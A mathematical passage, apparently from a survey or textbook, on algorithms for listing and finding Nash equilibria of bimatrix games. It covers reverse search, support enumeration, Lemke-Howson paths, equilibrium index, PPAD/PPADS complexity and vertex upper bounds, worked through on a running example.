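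| (0, 1/6) | 1, 2, 5 | x₁ = x₂ = 0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 1 | none |

The three solutions other than the origin satisfy the remaining inequalities of P, so they give the three equilibria. The calculation does not produce the vertices of P for pure rows 2 and 3.

In a degenerate game, the equations in step 3 can describe a larger face, and the program lists the vertices of that face. For d in the previous section's game with both ties, these vertices are (1/3, 0, 0) and a, the two ends of an edge. The program misses no extreme equilibrium, because any vertex of P that pairs with d must lie on this edge.

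Savani and von Stengel (2014) show such output in *Game Theory Explorer* for a 2 × 4 game in which the row player moves first and the column player sees the move. Their software lists four extreme equilibria, two for each row, and groups them into two segments. Along each segment, the column player varies the planned reply to the move the row player doesn't make.

### Reverse search and exact arithmetic

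The program lrsNash, which Avis, Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel described in 2010, follows this plan. It lists the vertices by *reverse search*, a method of Avis and Fukuda that does not need to store the vertices it has visited.

Reverse search begins with a rule that leads from every vertex to one fixed vertex, as the simplex method does when it minimizes a linear function. On the pentagon Q, the rule could be to move to the neighbour where 2y₄ + y₅ is smallest, and to stop when no neighbour has a smaller value. The values are 0 at the origin, 1/6 at (0, 1/6), 1/3 at c, 5/9 at d and 2/3 at (1/3, 0). The rule leads from d to c, then to (0, 1/6) and then to the origin, and it leads from (1/3, 0) directly to the origin. These moves form a tree with the origin as its root.

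The search runs through the tree backwards. It starts at the origin and goes to a neighbour only if the rule leads from that neighbour to the current vertex. From the origin it visits (1/3, 0) but does not continue to d, because the rule leads from d to c. It returns to the origin and visits (0, 1/6), c and d in turn. It stops at d, because the rule leads from (1/3, 0) to the origin and not to d. The search visits each vertex once, although the pentagon's edges form a closed loop.

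Each move along an edge is a *pivot*, which solves the slack equations for a different set of variables. At the origin of Q the equations are

r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅, r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅, r₃ = 1 − 6y₅.

Raising y₅ from zero makes r₃ reach zero first, at y₅ = 1/6. Solving for y₅ instead of r₃ and multiplying by 6 gives

6y₅ = 1 − r₃, 6r₁ = 3 − 18y₄ + 3r₃, 6r₂ = 1 − 12y₄ + 5r₃.

Now y₄ can rise until r₂ reaches zero, at y₄ = 1/12. The next pivot gives

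12y₄ = 1 − 6r₂ + 5r₃, 12y₅ = 2 − 2r₃, 12r₁ = 3 + 18r₂ − 9r₃.

Setting r₂ and r₃ to zero gives the vertex c = (1/12, 1/6) and the slack r₁ = 1/4. The common factor 12 is the determinant of the submatrix of A with rows 2 and 3. Multiplying out a pivot introduces an extra factor equal to the previous common factor, here 6, which always divides out exactly. The program can therefore work in whole numbers no larger than determinants of the payoffs.

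Exact arithmetic matters because a label depends on an exact equality. In a 3 × 3 example in *Best response polytopes*, the Python library Nashpy computes a probability of about −2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ that should be 0, while Gambit, using fractions, computes exactly 0. The error is harmless here, but in a degenerate game a rounding error can add or remove a label. Gambit's documentation describes fractions as more precise but slower than floating-point numbers. Since version 16.3.0, Gambit can also call lrsNash.

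The *Man page of lrsnash* gives a 3 × 2 game whose matrix A is that of the running game with the rows in reverse order. The program finds three equilibria, using eight pivots for each player. This approach becomes slow for larger games, and Savani's online solver, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, accepts matrices of at most 15 × 15.

### Branching on complementarity

Vertex enumeration also visits vertices that have no partner. *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, by Audet, Hansen and two co-authors, avoids many of these with an algorithm called EEE. It uses the fact that in an equilibrium every pure strategy is either unplayed or a best response. EEE builds a tree by repeatedly picking a pure strategy and splitting the problem into these two cases. At each node it solves two linear programs, one for each player, in which the other player's strategy determines the objective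 function. It abandons a branch if no pair of strategies satisfies the conditions collected so far.

In the running game, we begin with column 5. If it is unplayed, the column player uses only column 4, so row 1 is the only best response and we get the pure equilibrium. If column 5 is a best response, we split on row 3. Further branching leaves only (b, d) when row 3 is unplayed and only (a, c) when it is a best response.

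Audet, Belhaiza and Hansen (2006), in *Enumeration of All the Extreme Equilibria in Game Theory*, wrote the same choices as a linear program with some variables restricted to 0 and 1. For row i there is a variable wᵢ with

xᵢ + wᵢ ≤ 1 and u − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ Lwᵢ,

where x and y are the unscaled strategies and L is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of A. If wᵢ = 0, the second inequality forces row i to be a best response. If wᵢ = 1, the first forces row i to be unplayed, and the second always holds, since no payoff can fall short of u by more than L. The columns have similar variables. This version also works for *polymatrix games*, in which several players each play a bimatrix game with every other player and add up the payoffs. EEE does not extend to these directly.

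Audet and colleagues compared the two methods on random games with payoffs between 0 and 10, solving ten games for each size and density. The *density* is the share of payoffs that are not zero. The averages for 10 × 10 games were:

| density | extreme equilibria | 0–1 program | EEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 271.7 | 543 s | 8,311 s |
| 0.25 | 247 | 55.8 s | 7,109 s |
| 0.50 | 5.6 | 0.98 s | 0.23 s |
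| 1.00 | 10.4 | 3.18 s | 0.54 s |

EEE is faster than the other method when most payoffs are nonzero, and its advantage grows with the size of the game. For 14 × 14 games at full density, EEE took 3.5 seconds and the other method took 41.12. Games with many zero payoffs have more ties and weakly dominated strategies, and EEE's tree becomes very large. At density 0.25, EEE's tree had about 19 million nodes, while the other method's had 12,380. The times come from an old workstation, so only their ratios are still informative.

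The original experiments with EEE covered games up to 29 × 29 and, with one dimension fixed at 5, up to 700 × 5. The number of extreme equilibria grew exponentially with game size but stayed moderate in these games. In 2010, Avis and colleagues compared lrsNash with a modified EEE and found strengths and weaknesses in both.

### Support enumeration

*Support enumeration*, which Dickhaut and Kaplan programmed in 1991, checks every pair of supports, one for each player, without using the polytopes. For each pair, it solves for the column player's probabilities that make all the rows in the support equally good, and for the row player's probabilities that do the same for the columns. The pair gives an equilibrium if all these probabilities are positive and no strategy outside the supports gives a higher payoff.

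In a nondegenerate game, only pairs of supports of equal size need testing. The running game has six such pairs with one strategy per player and three with two strategies per player. The pair of rows 1 and 3 with both columns fails the test, because row 2 has a higher payoff when rows 1 and 3 have equal payoffs.

Each of the nine tests corresponds to a choice of two labels for a point of Q, excluding the choice that gives the origin. If the row player's support is I and the column player's is J, the labels are the rows in I and the columns outside J. In general, there are C(m+n, n) − 1 ways to choose n of the m + n labels, again excluding the origin. Support enumeration tests all of these choices, while vertex enumeration visits only those that give a vertex.

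For n × n games, the number of support pairs grows roughly like 4ⁿ, while the number of vertices of one polytope grows at most like 2.6ⁿ, by a bound derived later. A 20 × 20 game has about 138 billion support pairs but at most 40 million vertices per polytope. The difference is also large when one player has few strategies. For a fixed number of rows m and a growing number of columns n, *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* gives on the order of nᵐ steps for support enumeration and n^⌊m/2⌋ vertices, where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. A 4 × 100 game has about 4.6 million support pairs, but its polytope P has at most 5,252 vertices.

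### Why no listing method can be much faster

Any algorithm that lists every equilibrium needs at least one step per equilibrium. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* constructs m × n games in which, as n grows with m fixed, all but a fraction of order 1/n of the largest possible number of vertices belong to equilibria. In these games a list of equilibria is almost as long as a list of vertices, so an algorithm can improve on vertex enumeration only by spending less time on each vertex.

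For n × n games, the largest known numbers of equilibria grow like 2.414ⁿ, while the upper bound on the number of vertices grows like 2.6ⁿ. An algorithm could exploit this gap, but for 20 × 20 games it is only a factor of about 4.

This argument concerns the worst case. The random 14 × 14 games at full density had an average of 25.2 extreme equilibria, although a polytope of this size can have 155,040 vertices. The number of equilibria to list therefore does not rule out a much faster method for such games.

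### Games with low-rank payoff matrices

Some large games have a simpler structure that reduces the work. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. If A + B has rank 1, it can be written as ghᵀ for two vectors g and h, and the column player's payoff is

xᵀBy = (xᵀg)(hᵀy) − xᵀAy.

Replacing xᵀg by a fixed number λ makes the column player's payoff λhᵀy − xᵀAy. Subtracting λhᵀy from the row player's payoff does not change which rows are best responses, and gives a zero-sum game. Its equilibria are equilibria of the original game exactly when xᵀg = λ. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* finds every equilibrium by following a single path through the solutions for all values of λ, even if the game is degenerate. The path can be long because rank-1 games can have exponentially many equilibria. In 2007, *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* called it a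 widely open question how to exploit a fixed rank greater than 1 when listing equilibria.

Feinstein and colleagues assume instead that A and B each have low rank, which is a stronger condition. They choose a nonzero number t and compute the *singular value decomposition* A + tB = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of size k × k and k is the rank of A + tB. Usually the payoff matrices then satisfy

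A = UĀVᵀ and B = UB̄Vᵀ, with Ā = UᵀAV and B̄ = UᵀBV.

The row player's strategy x affects the payoffs only through the k numbers Uᵀx, and the column player's strategy y only through Vᵀy. We can therefore replace x by Uᵀx and y by Vᵀy, which gives a *reduced game* with the k × k matrices Ā and B̄. Each player's strategies in this game form a polytope in k dimensions, the image of that player's original set of mixed strategies. The polytope can still have a vertex for every original pure strategy, but listing vertices is much easier in a few dimensions than in hundreds.

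The reduction works exactly when the columns of A and B together span a space of dimension k and the rows do too. It fails for A = ((0,1), (0,1)) and B = ((0,1), (0,0)), because their columns together span two dimensions but A + tB has rank 1 for every t. The condition held in most of the paper's random examples.

The method lists the vertices of the two polyhedra above the reduced game's upper envelopes and tests every pair. For ten random 500 × 500 games in which A and B had rank at most 2, so that k was at most 4, solving the reduced game took about 10 seconds on average. This does not include the time to list the extreme equilibria of the original game.

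The original and reduced games can have different numbers of extreme equilibria, because many strategies x can have the same image Uᵀx. In an 8 × 9 example with matrices of rank 2, the original game had 16 extreme equilibria and the reduced game had 12. Both had four maximal pairs of *Nash faces*, which correspond to the maximal Nash subsets. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the maximal pairs of the two games always correspond one to one, and that corresponding equilibria have the same payoffs. One can therefore recover the whole equilibrium set of the original game from the reduced one.

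Turning a reduced game back into an ordinary bimatrix game, with a pure strategy for each corner of the strategy sets, would undo the benefit of reducing it. In one example, a game with 2 × 2 payoff matrices and eight-cornered strategy sets had 5 extreme equilibria, which took about 0.1 seconds to compute. The equivalent 8 × 8 bimatrix game had 148, which took about 20 seconds.

### The difficulty of counting equilibria

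There is strong evidence that no fast method exists even for counting the equilibria without listing them. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a bimatrix game has more than one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) showed, by turning a logical formula into a game, that counting the equilibria is #P-hard.

The formula has N variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause is a set of *literals*, that is, variables or their negations, and it holds if at least one of them is true. An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if every clause holds. In the game, both players have the same strategies, one for each literal, each variable and each clause, and one default strategy. In one version of the construction, a player's payoffs are:

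| own strategy | against a literal | against any other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| literal | 1, or −2 against its negation | −2 |
| variable | 2, or 2 − N against its own two literals | −2 |
| clause | 2, or 2 − N against a literal in the clause | −2 |
| default | 1 | 1, or 0 against the default strategy |

It is always an equilibrium for both players to use the default strategy, since neither gains by deviating. Each satisfying assignment gives one more equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly over its N true literals and each gets 1. The other strategies rule out any further equilibria. If a player gives the two literals of some variable a total probability below 1/N, the opponent gets more than 1 by switching to that variable's strategy. If the literals make some clause false, the opponent gets 2 by switching to that clause. The number of equilibria is therefore the number of satisfying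 assignments plus one. For example, the formula "p or q" has three satisfying assignments, and its 8 × 8 game has four equilibria. The game is degenerate, because some unplayed strategies also give exactly 1, but all its equilibria are isolated points.

Counting equilibria is thus #P-hard, because it would also count a formula's satisfying assignments. If the formula has none, the default equilibrium is the only one, so proving that a game has only one equilibrium is as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Unless P = NP, every method that lists all equilibria is therefore slow on some games with only one. Following a path of vertices finds one equilibrium of any nondegenerate game but does not determine whether there are others.

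## Why the number of equilibria is odd

The running game has three Nash equilibria, the 3 × 3 coordination game has seven and matching pennies has one. Lemke and Howson proved, by following paths along the edges of P and Q, that every nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The same paths divide the equilibria into two types, with exactly one more of the first type than of the second.

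### Paths with a missing label

Choose a label h and consider all pairs (x, y), with x in P and y in Q, that together have every label except possibly h. In a nondegenerate game x has at most m labels and y at most n, so the pair has either m + n or m + n − 1 labels, counting a label twice if both points have it. If it has m + n, both points are vertices, and if it has m + n − 1, one point is a vertex and the other lies inside an edge.

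These pairs of vertices are the nodes of a network. Each link moves one point along an edge of its polytope while the other point stays fixed. To leave a node, we must drop a label from one of the two points, and the remaining labels must still include every label other than h.

- If the node is completely labelled, each label occurs exactly once. We can drop only h, so the node has one link.
- If h is missing at the node, m + n places hold only m + n − 1 different labels. Exactly one label occurs twice, once on x and once on y. We can drop it from either point, so the node has two links.

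A finite network in which every node has one or two links consists of separate paths and cycles. Every path has two ends, and the ends are exactly the completely labelled pairs, so there is an even number of these pairs. One of them is the artificial equilibrium (0, 0), which leaves an odd number of Nash equilibria. This result, the *parity theorem*, also proves that at least one equilibrium exists, without using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

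The *Lemke–Howson algorithm* follows the path that starts at (0, 0). The only free choice is the missing label h. Each step follows an edge and picks up a new label at its far end. If the new label is h, the algorithm has found an equilibrium. Otherwise the other point already has this label, and the algorithm drops it there. The path cannot return to an earlier node, because that node would need a third link, so it must end at an equilibrium.

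The theorem is a useful check on software. If a program lists an even number of equilibria, either the list is incomplete or the game is degenerate. For example, consider a 2 × 2 game in which both players get 1 if they both play their first strategies and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, one in which both players use their first strategies and one in which both use their second. It is degenerate because both rows are best responses to the second column.

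### The paths in the running game

Let 2 be the missing label. The path from (0, 0) takes four steps:

1. Dropping label 2 in P leads from the origin to pure row 2, which has labels 1, 3 and 5. Column 5 is the best response to row 2, but the column player's point is still the origin, so label 5 occurs twice.
2. Dropping label 5 in Q leads to pure column 5, with labels 3 and 4. Row 3 is the best response to column 5, and the row player does not use it yet.
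3. Dropping label 3 in P brings row 3 into the mixture until column 4 becomes as good as column 5. This happens at a, with labels 1, 4 and 5.
4. Dropping label 4 in Q brings column 4 into the mixture until row 2 becomes as good as row 3. This happens at c, with labels 2 and 3, and the path ends because it has picked up label 2.

During steps 2 and 3, the row player uses row 2 although row 3 gives a higher payoff against column 5. The missing label allows only this violation of the equilibrium condition.

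A second path with the same missing label starts at the pure equilibrium, where the row player's vertex has labels 2, 3 and 4 and the column player's has labels 1 and 5. Dropping label 2 in P leads to b and picks up label 5. Dropping label 5 in Q then leads to d and picks up label 2, so the path ends at (b, d). Of the 30 pairs of vertices, only eight have all the labels except possibly 2, five on the first path and three on the second.

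The other missing labels give different paths, some of which join different equilibria.

| missing label | path from (0, 0) ends at | steps | the other path joins | steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pure equilibrium | 2 | (a, c) and (b, d) | 2 |
| 2 | (a, c) | 4 | pure equilibrium and (b, d) | 2 |
| 3 | pure equilibrium | 3 | (a, c) and (b, d) | 2 |
| 4 | pure equilibrium | 2 | (a, c) and (b, d) | 3 |
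| 5 | (a, c) | 4 | pure equilibrium and (b, d) | 2 |

### A bonus that shrinks to zero

Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani describe the algorithm in economic terms in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010). The player whose strategy has the missing label gets a bonus for using it, large enough that the game has only one equilibrium. The path follows this equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero.

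In the running game, let the row player get an extra β for playing row 2. If β > 1, row 2 strictly dominates the other rows, and the only equilibrium is row 2 against column 5. At β = 1, row 3 is equally good against column 5, and the row player can move from row 2 to the mixture (0, 3/5, 2/5), where column 4 becomes a best response. Rows 2 and 3 tie when β = 3y₅ − 2, so β then falls to 0 as y₅ falls from 1 to 2/3. This is the path from (0, 0) to (a, c).

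Along the second path, the bonus β rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The pure equilibrium remains as β rises. At β = 1, rows 1 and 2 tie against column 4, and the row player can move to (2/3, 1/3, 0). As β falls, y₅ rises from 0 to 1/3, and the path reaches (b, d). The game therefore has three equilibria when β is between 0 and 1, and one when β is greater than 1. The number stays odd because two equilibria meet and disappear together.

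### The index

Shapley gave each equilibrium a sign, now called its *index*, so that the two ends of every path have opposite signs. To define it, write all the constraints with "≤", so that xᵢ ≥ 0 becomes −xᵢ ≤ 0, and treat (x, y) as a single point with m + n coordinates. At a completely labelled pair, each label belongs to exactly one binding constraint. Let N be the square matrix whose line i holds the coefficients of the binding constraint with label i. The index is

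(−1)^(m+n+1) · sign(det N).

The determinant is nonzero because the binding constraints of a nondegenerate game are linearly independent. At (0, 0), N has −1 everywhere on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is (−1)^(m+n). Multiplying by the first factor therefore gives the artificial equilibrium index −1 in games of every size.

At (b, d) in the running game, the binding constraints are those of rows 1 and 2 in Q, x₃ ≥ 0, and those of columns 4 and 5 in P. The lines of N are

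(0, 0, 0, 3, 3), (0, 0, 0, 2, 5), (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), (3, 2, 3, 0, 0), (2, 4, 0, 0, 0).

The determinant is −72. Since m + n = 5, the index has the same sign as the determinant, so it is −1.

The proof that the ends of a path have opposite indices starts with a single edge. The two vertices of an edge share all but one of their binding constraints. Suppose a constraint with coefficient vector p binds only at the first vertex, and one with coefficient vector q binds only at the second. If we replace p by q in the matrix of coefficient vectors and keep the shared constraints in the same positions, the determinant changes sign.

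Let t be the vector from the first vertex to the second. With the shared rows fixed, the determinant is a linear function f of the remaining row, and it is zero exactly when that row is a linear combination of the shared ones. The shared constraints bind along the whole edge, so their coefficient vectors are perpendicular to t, and there are enough of them to span all the vectors perpendicular to t. Therefore f(v) = c(v·t) for some nonzero number c. The first constraint, with coefficient vector p, stops binding as we move along t, so p·t < 0. The second, with coefficient vector q, starts to bind, so q·t > 0. Hence f(p) and f(q) have opposite signs.

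Along a path with missing label h, each step replaces the constraint in line h with a new one, which changes the sign of the determinant. If the new constraint has another label g, line g already holds an older constraint with that label. Exchanging lines g and h restores the sign and moves the older constraint to line h, where the next step drops it. If the new constraint has label h, the path ends at an equilibrium and no exchange follows. The two ends of the path therefore have opposite signs.

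Along the path from (0, 0) to (a, c) in the running game, the determinant starts at −1 and changes as follows.

| step | pair reached | label picked up | determinant after the step | after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pure row 2, origin | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | pure row 2, pure column 5 | 3 | 24 | −24 |
| 3 | a, pure column 5 | 4 | 72 | −72 |
| 4 | a, c | 2 | 144 | none needed |

For any missing label, the paths match each completely labelled pair of index +1 with one of index −1, so there are equally many of each. The pair (0, 0) has index −1 but is not an equilibrium, so a nondegenerate game has r Nash equilibria of index +1 and r − 1 of index −1, for some r ≥ 1. Their indices therefore add up to +1, and a unique equilibrium always has index +1.

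The index given here has the opposite sign to the one in Shapley's paper. According to von Schemde, one reason for the change is that pure equilibria and unique equilibria now have index +1.

### The index from the payoffs in the support

Most lines of N contain little information. Each of the m + n − 2k unplayed strategies gives a line with −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where k is the size of each player's support. Removing these lines and the matching columns leaves a factor of (−1)^(m+n−2k), which equals (−1)^(m+n). The remaining 2k × 2k matrix has A_IJ in its upper right block, B_IJᵀ in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere, where I and J are the supports. Its determinant is (−1)ᵏ det A_IJ · det B_IJ. Putting the factors together gives

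index = (−1)^(k+1) · sign(det A_IJ · det B_IJ).

| equilibrium | k | det A_IJ | det B_IJ | index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 and column 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| (b, d) | 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| (a, c) | 2 | 12 | −12 | +1 |

At a pure equilibrium the two determinants are the players' payoffs, which are positive, so every pure equilibrium has index +1. Since there is one more equilibrium with index +1 than with index −1, a nondegenerate game with p pure equilibria has at least p − 1 mixed equilibria. In the coordination game the submatrices are identity matrices, so an equilibrium in which each player uses k strategies has index (−1)^(k+1). For n = 3, the three pure equilibria and the completely mixed one have index +1, and the three equilibria with two strategies per player have index −1.

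The formula is valid only when both equilibrium payoffs are positive, as they always are in a game whose P and Q are bounded. Subtracting 5 from every entry of A doesn't change the equilibria of the running game, but it changes det A_IJ at (a, c) from 12 to −3, so the formula gives the wrong sign. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a column of −1s, a row of 1s and a 0 in the corner to each k × k matrix C before taking the determinant. The larger determinant equals det C divided by the player's payoff. At (a, c) it is 12/4 = 3 before the subtraction and −3/−1 = 3 after it.

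The formula also shows that adding unplayed strategies does not change the index of an equilibrium, because only the payoffs within the supports matter. Adding such strategies therefore can't make an equilibrium of index −1 the only equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. Von Schemde proved Hofbauer's conjecture that every equilibrium of index +1 can be made the only equilibrium in this way.

Adding one column to the running game makes its pure equilibrium the only equilibrium. The new column, column 6, gives the column player payoffs of 5/2, 5 and 5 against the three rows, and gives the row player 10, 0 and 0. It strictly dominates column 5. Without column 5, row 1 strictly dominates the other rows, and the column player's best response to row 1 is column 4.

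Index +1 is also necessary for some kinds of stability. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a result of DeMichelis and Germano about processes in which players gradually adjust their strategies. Under certain assumptions on the process, if play returns to an isolated equilibrium after any small disturbance, that equilibrium must have index +1. However, some equilibria of index +1 are unstable under particular learning rules.

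In a degenerate game, each component of equilibria has an index, and the indices again add up to +1. The index of a component is the sum of the indices of the equilibria that appear near it after a small generic change to the payoffs. A component with index 0 may disappear completely after such a change. In the 2 × 2 game above with exactly two equilibria, the equilibrium in which both players use their second strategies has index 0. If we raise both payoffs there from 0 to a small positive number, two equilibria replace it, the pure one with index +1 and a nearby mixed one with index −1. If we lower them, the equilibrium disappears. Von Schemde shows that every integer is the index of a component in some bimatrix game.

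### Neighbouring equilibrium vertices

If two equilibrium vertices of P are the ends of an edge, their equilibria have opposite indices. Ickstadt and colleagues prove this with a two-step path. Let x and x′ be the two vertices, with partners y and y′. Since x and x′ share an edge, they have m − 1 labels in common. Let h be the other label of x, and g the other label of x′. Of the n + 1 labels outside the common set, x has only h, so y has all the others, including g. Likewise, y′ has all of them except g. So y and y′ have n − 1 labels in common and are also the ends of an edge.

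The path starts at (x, y) with missing label h. Dropping h in P leads to x′, which picks up g. Since y already has g, the path drops g in Q and arrives at y′, which picks up h. The path therefore joins the equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′), so they have opposite indices.

In the running game, the equilibrium vertices of P form a chain along three edges of the prism, from the origin to pure row 1, then to b and then to a. Their indices are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Neighbouring equilibrium vertices have opposite indices, which limits how many vertices of a polytope can belong to equilibria. For instance, a triangular face has at most two equilibrium vertices, because its three corners are all neighbours. Each of the prism's two triangles has exactly two.

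### Equilibria that the paths miss

The algorithm can't go directly from (0, 0) to an equilibrium of index −1, because (0, 0) also has index −1. In the running game, no choice of missing label leads from (0, 0) to (b, d). *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* gives a 2 × 2 game of rank 1 with the same property, in which the algorithm finds both pure equilibria but never the mixed one.

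A simple remedy is to start again from an equilibrium that the algorithm has found, using a different missing label. In the running game, label 2 leads from (0, 0) to (a, c), and label 1 then leads from (a, c) to (b, d). This suggests a way to find all the equilibria, but it doesn't always work. Shapley published a counterexample that he attributed to Robert Wilson:

A = ((0, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0), (3, 0, 1)), B = ((0, 2, 3), (3, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1)).

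The rows have labels 1 to 3 and the columns have labels 4 to 6. The game is *symmetric*, meaning that it looks the same to both players, and it has three equilibria:

| equilibrium | each player's probabilities | payoff to each player | index |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| two strategies each | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| completely mixed | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 1 | +1 |

For each of the six missing labels, the path from (0, 0) leads to the pure equilibrium. For example, with label 3 missing, the first step in P leads to pure row 3, whose best response is column 6, and the second step in Q leads to pure column 6, whose best response is row 3. Since only one path starts at the pure equilibrium for each missing label, all six of its paths lead back to (0, 0). The two mixed equilibria are connected only to each other, so we never find them by restarting from (0, 0) or the pure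 equilibrium, although one of them gives both players twice the payoff of the pure equilibrium.

Adding a suitable constant to one column of A reduces the rank of A + B in Wilson's game from 3 to 2 without changing the equilibria. The same phenomenon can therefore occur in games of rank 2. The 2007 paper on rank-1 games left open whether it can occur when the rank is 1.

### Exponentially long paths

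The path to even one equilibrium can be extremely long. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs d × d games for every even d, using the dual cyclic polytopes, which have as many vertices as possible. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies. Whichever of the 2d labels is missing, the path to this equilibrium takes exponentially many steps.

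| d | shortest path | longest path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 88 |
| 8 | 40 | 376 |
| 20 | 3,192 | 2,178,308 |

A long path splits into segments that are copies of segments from the game with d − 2 strategies per player, joined by single steps. The numbers of nodes on the segments are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. As d increases, the number of nodes on the longest path takes every third value in this sequence. The longest paths therefore grow like 2.06ᵈ, and the shortest like 1.43ᵈ.

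These games are easy for other methods. Support enumeration, for example, finds the equilibrium immediately if it begins with the pair of full supports. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to d × 2d games, in which the row player uses all d rows in every equilibrium and the column player uses half of the 2d columns. The number of equilibria grows exponentially, but the number of possible supports grows much faster. If we shuffle the columns at random, support enumeration tests about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ supports on average before it finds an equilibrium. Every Lemke–Howson path is still exponentially long.

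*Unit Vector Games*, by the same two authors, constructs games with both properties more simply. In these games, each column of one payoff matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so one labelled polytope is enough to describe the paths.

All these games are worst cases. Savani and von Stengel cite a proof by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that random games are likely to have an equilibrium with small supports, which support enumeration finds quickly.

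### PPAD and PPADS

Long paths rule out one algorithm as a fast general method, and computational complexity theory gives evidence that no other algorithm is one either. The usual evidence, NP-completeness, concerns yes-or-no questions, and asking whether an equilibrium exists is not useful because the answer is always yes. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou, inspired in part by the Lemke–Howson algorithm, defined *PPAD*, a class of search problems for which a path argument guarantees a solution.

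The standard problem in PPAD is about a network of one-way links, in which each node has at most one link coming in and at most one going out. The network can have exponentially many nodes, so the input describes it with two small programs that compute the next node and the previous node. The input also includes a *source*, a node with a link going out but none coming in. The line that starts there must end somewhere, and the task is to find any other end of a line. This can be another source or a *sink*, a node with a link coming in but none going out. A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it efficiently into this one. It is *PPAD-complete* if we can also translate every problem in PPAD efficiently into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all.

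The Lemke–Howson paths have the required form. The nodes are the pairs of vertices with all labels except possibly h. Pivoting gives the neighbours of a node, and the sign of the determinant there shows which direction is forward. If each path is directed from its end of index −1 to its end of index +1, then (0, 0) is the given source, the equilibria of index −1 are the other sources, and those of index +1 are the sinks. In the running game with missing label 2, one path runs from (0, 0) to (a, c) and the other from (b, d) to the pure equilibrium.

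This shows that finding an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is in PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the harder direction in 2006 by translating every problem in PPAD into a two-player game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already proved a similar result for games with more players. Finding one equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore PPAD-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

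*The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1 and very few are 1. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-hard for these games if the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

Asking for an equilibrium of index +1 rules out the sources as answers. The corresponding class is *PPADS*, in which the task is to find a sink. Since a sink is always a valid answer to the PPAD problem, every problem in PPAD is also in PPADS, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. In September 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate game is PPADS-complete. Membership follows from the directed Lemke–Howson paths. To prove hardness, they start with an arbitrary network and build a game from it in three stages:

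1. They draw the lines of the network in a square and define a continuous map from the square to itself. The map has one fixed point for each sink and one for each source except the given one.
2. They turn the search for a fixed point into a linear complementarity problem.
3. They turn that problem into a bimatrix game and change the payoffs slightly to make it nondegenerate.

A translation might preserve the solutions but mix up their signs, so the proof tracks a determinant through every stage. Sinks become equilibria of index +1, and sources become equilibria of index −1. According to the paper, this is the first PPADS-complete equilibrium problem whose input is just two payoff matrices, with no program included. Constantinos Daskalakis asked for a natural PPADS-complete problem with this kind of input in 2019.

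The Lemke–Howson algorithm always finds an equilibrium of index +1, but finding the one at the end of a particular path appears to be harder. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved that finding even one of the equilibria that the algorithm would reach is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find where one of the paths ends.

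## Upper bounds on the number of equilibria

In a nondegenerate game, each vertex has at most one partner, and the two origins are partners in the artificial equilibrium. The game therefore has fewer Nash equilibria than either polytope has vertices. In the running game, P has six vertices and Q has five, so there are at most four Nash equilibria, and at most three because the number is odd. To apply this argument to games of any size, we need the largest number of vertices that P and Q can have.

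### The Upper Bound Theorem

The polytope P of an m × n game has m dimensions and at most m + n facets. McMullen proved in 1970 that such a polytope has at most g(m, n) vertices, where

g(m, n) = C(n+ℓ, ℓ) + C(n+ℓ−1, ℓ−1) if m = 2ℓ,

g(m, n) = 2·C(n+ℓ, ℓ) if m = 2ℓ + 1,

and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Exchanging m and n gives the bound for Q.

For simple polytopes, this *Upper Bound Theorem* has a short proof. Choose a linear function that has a different value at each vertex, call this value the vertex's height, and direct every edge upwards. Let hᵢ be the number of vertices with exactly i incoming edges. Each vertex has m edges, so h₀ + h₁ + … + hₘ is the number of vertices. In the running game, the height x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ gives h = (1, 2, 2, 1) for the prism P.

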